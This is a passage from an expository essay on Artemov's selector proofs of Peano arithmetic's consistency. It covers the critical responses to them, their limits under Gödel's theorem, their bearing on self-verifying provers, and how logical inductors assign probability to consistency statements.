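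Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, bases the claim on what he calls a *selector proof*. It applies to an endless list of statements F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, and has two parts. The *selector* s is a program that takes a number n and builds a PA proof of F(n). The *verifier* is a single PA proof that the selector always works:

> For every x, s(x) is a PA proof of F(x).

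Artemov points out that mathematicians use such proofs all the time. To show in arithmetic that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a recipe. For x + 1 and x + 2, the recipe computes the coefficients of x² + 3x + 2 and proves that (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 3x + 2. They also convince themselves that the recipe works for every pair, so one finite argument covers infinitely many theorems.

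For consistency, F(n) is the statement that n does not code a PA derivation of 0 = 1. Artemov's selector works like Pudlák's upper bound. Given a derivation D, it finds the most complex formula in D and takes the partial truth definition for that level of complexity. It then builds a PA proof that every line of D is true and 0 = 1 is false, so D does not contain 0 = 1. PA proves that this procedure works for every D.

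This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA proves only that each F(x) is *provable*. The program Scan outputs "unsafe" if its input codes a contradiction in PA. PA proves that for every x there is a PA proof of Scan(x) = "safe". Concluding that Scan(x) = "safe" for every x requires the general principle that whatever PA proves is true, which PA cannot prove, by Löb's theorem.

Artemov argues that Hilbert's task never included this last conclusion. David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, wanted an operation on derivations and a proof that the operation always succeeds, which a selector proof provides. A derivation is a finite text, so its code is an ordinary number, but in non-standard structures the quantifier in Con(PA) also ranges over extra elements, which code no derivation anyone could write. According to Artemov, logicians who infer from Gödel's theorem that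 PA cannot prove its own consistency have replaced the original claim with a stronger one.

Artemov's simplest example starts from PA and adds Con(PA) as an axiom, then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on without end. Any derivation in the combined theory uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage. The next stage has an axiom stating that the earlier one is consistent, so the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. Artemov counts this as a proof, within the combined theory, of that theory's consistency, even though the theory does not prove the corresponding universal sentence.

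### Does Con(PA) claim too much?

The first critics replied on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, wrote that logicians had long known of similar results about schemas and that he saw no new philosophical insight in this one. In a later post, Chow (2019) argued that the appeal to non-standard structures would disqualify almost every formal statement about numbers. His example was the claim that no three whole numbers, positive or negative, have cubes that sum to 42, which was then an open question. If the claim were true but unprovable in PA, some non-standard structure would contain three extra elements whose cubes sum to 42. Nobody would infer that the usual formula fails to express the claim. (Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland refuted the claim later that year with three numbers of 17 digits each.)

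Richard Kimberly Heck (2019), a philosopher at Brown University, made a similar argument in the same thread. Whether a formula expresses a claim about numbers depends on its meaning for the ordinary numbers, where Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Non-standard structures help explain why PA does not prove Con(PA), but they do not change the formula's meaning. Heck asked Artemov how Con(PA) differs from the Paris–Harrington theorem, a true statement about colourings of finite sets that PA cannot prove. The usual formula for that theorem is also false in some non-standard structures, yet logicians accept that it expresses the theorem.

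Gadsby's later paper, *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), makes Heck's question harder to avoid. It lists the Paris–Harrington theorem among the statements that have selector proofs in PA. If a selector proof is enough for PA to prove its own consistency, it should also be enough for PA to prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a standard textbook example of a natural statement that PA cannot prove. Artemov could accept this, but his claim would then concern a new and weaker meaning of "prove" and would not be a discovery about consistency in particular.

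### A selector that only checks

Even if selector proofs are a legitimate kind of proof, an inconsistent theory can have one of its own consistency. Adding 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom gives an inconsistent theory, T. Heck showed that a fairly weak part of PA proves that, for every n, T proves that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 from T's axioms. The argument has two cases. If a theory is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including the statement that n does not code a contradiction. If it is consistent, that statement is true, and the theory can prove it by a finite computation on n.

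In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) called Heck's analysis a misunderstanding, because he had discussed the condition it examined only to reject it. Heck (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Artemov's own proof is an informal proof of that same condition.

Artemov has since illustrated the difficulty with a contrived selector, which takes a number x and checks whether it codes a PA derivation of 0 = 1. If x does not code one, the selector writes out the check as a PA proof. If x does, the selector extends that derivation to a proof that x codes no contradiction, which is possible because everything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always produces a valid PA proof, so it meets the formal definition. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that every theory with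 a computable list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic has a selector of this kind, without assuming that the theory is consistent.

Artemov agrees that the contrived selector proves nothing about consistency. He wants to exclude it with an informal filter that requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument that the derivation contains no contradiction. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he replies to critics of the filter that traditional logicians need one too. Under Barkley Rosser's definition, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation comes earlier. PA easily proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense, but logicians dismiss this result because Rosser's formula does not express consistency.

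The comparison is only partly fair, because the traditional approach needs human judgement just once, to choose the sentence. After that, a small program can check any proposed proof of it. Artemov's filter requires judging the proof itself, since the genuine and the contrived selector prove the same list of statements and each has a valid verifier. No proof checker can tell them apart in the way he requires, which is a serious drawback in a certificate.

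The filter also does not remove the need to trust the axioms. In 2024 Artemov extended his genuine selector to every theory that contains PA, and the construction does not require the theory to be consistent. Suppose the theory is PA with 0 = 1 as an added axiom, and D is the one-line derivation "0 = 1". The selector builds a proof that the line is true, because it is an axiom, and a proof that 0 = 1 is not true. Together these prove, within the theory, that D does not contain 0 = 1. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how far one trusts the theory. His argument gives no new reason to believe the axioms of PA, though someone who already believes them learns that clearing any given derivation requires no further principle.

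### What a selector proof is worth

Gadsby proves an equivalence that shows how much the formal condition requires, without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. Let F(x) be any property a program can check, and let T be a theory with enough arithmetic.

> T has a selector proof of F exactly when T proves: if T is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x.

For the left-to-right direction, if F(x) were false for some x, the steps of the check could be turned into a proof of this in T. T would then prove both F(x) and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. The other direction uses Heck's two cases.

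Let T be PA and let F(x) be the statement that x codes no contradiction in PA. By Gadsby's equivalence, PA has a selector proof of its own consistency exactly when it proves "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Every theory proves the corresponding statement about itself, so the existence of a selector proof is not evidence of consistency. Only the particular argument inside the selector could provide such evidence, which is why Artemov depends heavily on his filter.

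The same equivalence also shows the method's limit. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), the theory obtained by adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom. For that, PA would have to prove that if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA). The larger theory would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem. Artemov cites this limit as evidence that his standard is demanding, since it excludes some true claims. It is demanding for stronger theories, but it excludes nothing when a theory is used to assess its own consistency. Selector proofs remain useful for comparing theories. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov, for example, used one to show that if PA is consistent, then so is PA with a weakened consistency axiom known as "slow consistency".

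Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, describes more precisely which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. He calls a selector proof *compact* if PA can prove that all the proofs the selector builds use axioms from one fixed finite set W. He credits Gadsby with observing that a compact selector proof always yields an ordinary proof of the universal sentence. This is because PA can prove, for any particular finite set of its axioms, that whatever follows from them is true. If PA proves that, for every x, W proves F(x), it can also prove that F(x) holds for every x. Gödel's theorem thus rules out compact proofs of consistency but not non-compact ones. In Artemov's genuine selector, the proofs need more and more induction axioms, without limit, as the derivations become more complex. His certificates grow with the range they cover, as the finite consistency proofs do.

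This is an informative result about Gödel's theorem, but it doesn't help with the filter. The contrived selector is also non-compact under this definition. If PA is consistent, every proof this selector builds is a routine check that needs only a few simple axioms. But PA cannot prove that the other case never arises, so it cannot prove that those axioms are always enough.

### Machines that verify themselves

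Artemov writes in his 2026 survey that these results remove a "perceived" logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. He also uses them against the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds surpass any machine because we can see that a consistent machine is consistent and the machine cannot.

Selector proofs do not remove the barrier for the agents in the previous section. Artemov proves that they add no new theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove that whatever a successor proves safe is safe. Selector proofs do use *explicit reflection*, the fact that for each particular proof p and sentence A, PA proves "if p is a proof of A, then A". An agent can use this to accept the conclusion of a proof it already has, but it could already do that by checking the proof.

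Artemov also suggests that selector proofs close a gap in ordinary verification. If PA proves that a program gives the right output on every input, relying on that result still requires assuming that PA is consistent. He argues that PA now supplies this assumption itself. But if PA were inconsistent, the same selector proof would still exist and every checker would still accept it. The proof therefore does not make inconsistency any less likely, and the certificate must still list PA's consistency as an assumption. Developers of proof assistants have built useful systems that lack a proof of their own consistency, so the lack of one was never a large barrier in practice.

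### Belief that grows without reaching certainty

Selector proofs do not establish how confident a person should be in PA after a long run of derivations without a contradiction. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses a closely related question by describing how a computer can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and revise them as proofs come in.

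The method resembles a betting market. Each day a *logical inductor* sets a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket on each statement. The ticket pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the inductor's degree of belief in the statement. A separate program keeps listing theorems of PA. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from winning an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. A trader's tickets can be valued under any assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far have not ruled out.

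Two of the results apply directly to consistency, provided PA is consistent. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows.

As n increases, the belief on day n in Con(PA, f(n)), the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof of length at most f(n) that ends in a contradiction, tends to 1. The belief in Con(PA), the statement that PA has no such proof of any length, tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

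With f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ), the inductor's probability on day n that no contradiction exists up to length f(n) approaches 1 as n grows, although that length is far beyond anything it has had time to check. If its prices for these statements kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy tickets each time and profit repeatedly, because every statement is true and PA eventually proves it. The same holds for any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms. If set theory is consistent, the inductor's probability that it has no contradictions up to length f(n) therefore also approaches 1, even if, as Pudlák conjectures, PA's proofs of such statements are enormous.

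The limit for Con(PA) is below 1 because another trader can bet on its negation. This trader buys one ticket at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, and never spends more than one dollar in total. By Gödel's theorem, PA never refutes the negation of Con(PA), so a payout on all the tickets remains possible. If the price fell to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of tickets for a dollar, which the condition forbids. The probability assigned to PA being inconsistent therefore stays above some positive number.

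As the system passes more tests, the conservative assessor can vouch for longer runs of future tests, but the guarantee for an unlimited future never rises, because the system might have a fault too rare to have shown up yet. Similarly, the logical inductor cannot rule out a contradiction beyond every number it can express, because PA itself does not rule one out.

In theory, a Bayesian who gives Con(PA) some initial probability, and spreads the rest over particular numbers at which the first contradiction might appear, will approach certainty in Con(PA) as checks rule out those numbers one by one. This assumes from the start that any contradiction must appear at a standard natural number. The assumption is correct, but no set of axioms that a computer can list captures it completely, so a reasoner that learns only from PA's theorems does not have it.

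These theorems describe how the beliefs behave in the long run but give no rate of convergence. A certifier therefore can't use them to calculate a confidence level after a million harmless derivations, the way the zero-failure bound lets them do after a million random tests. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.
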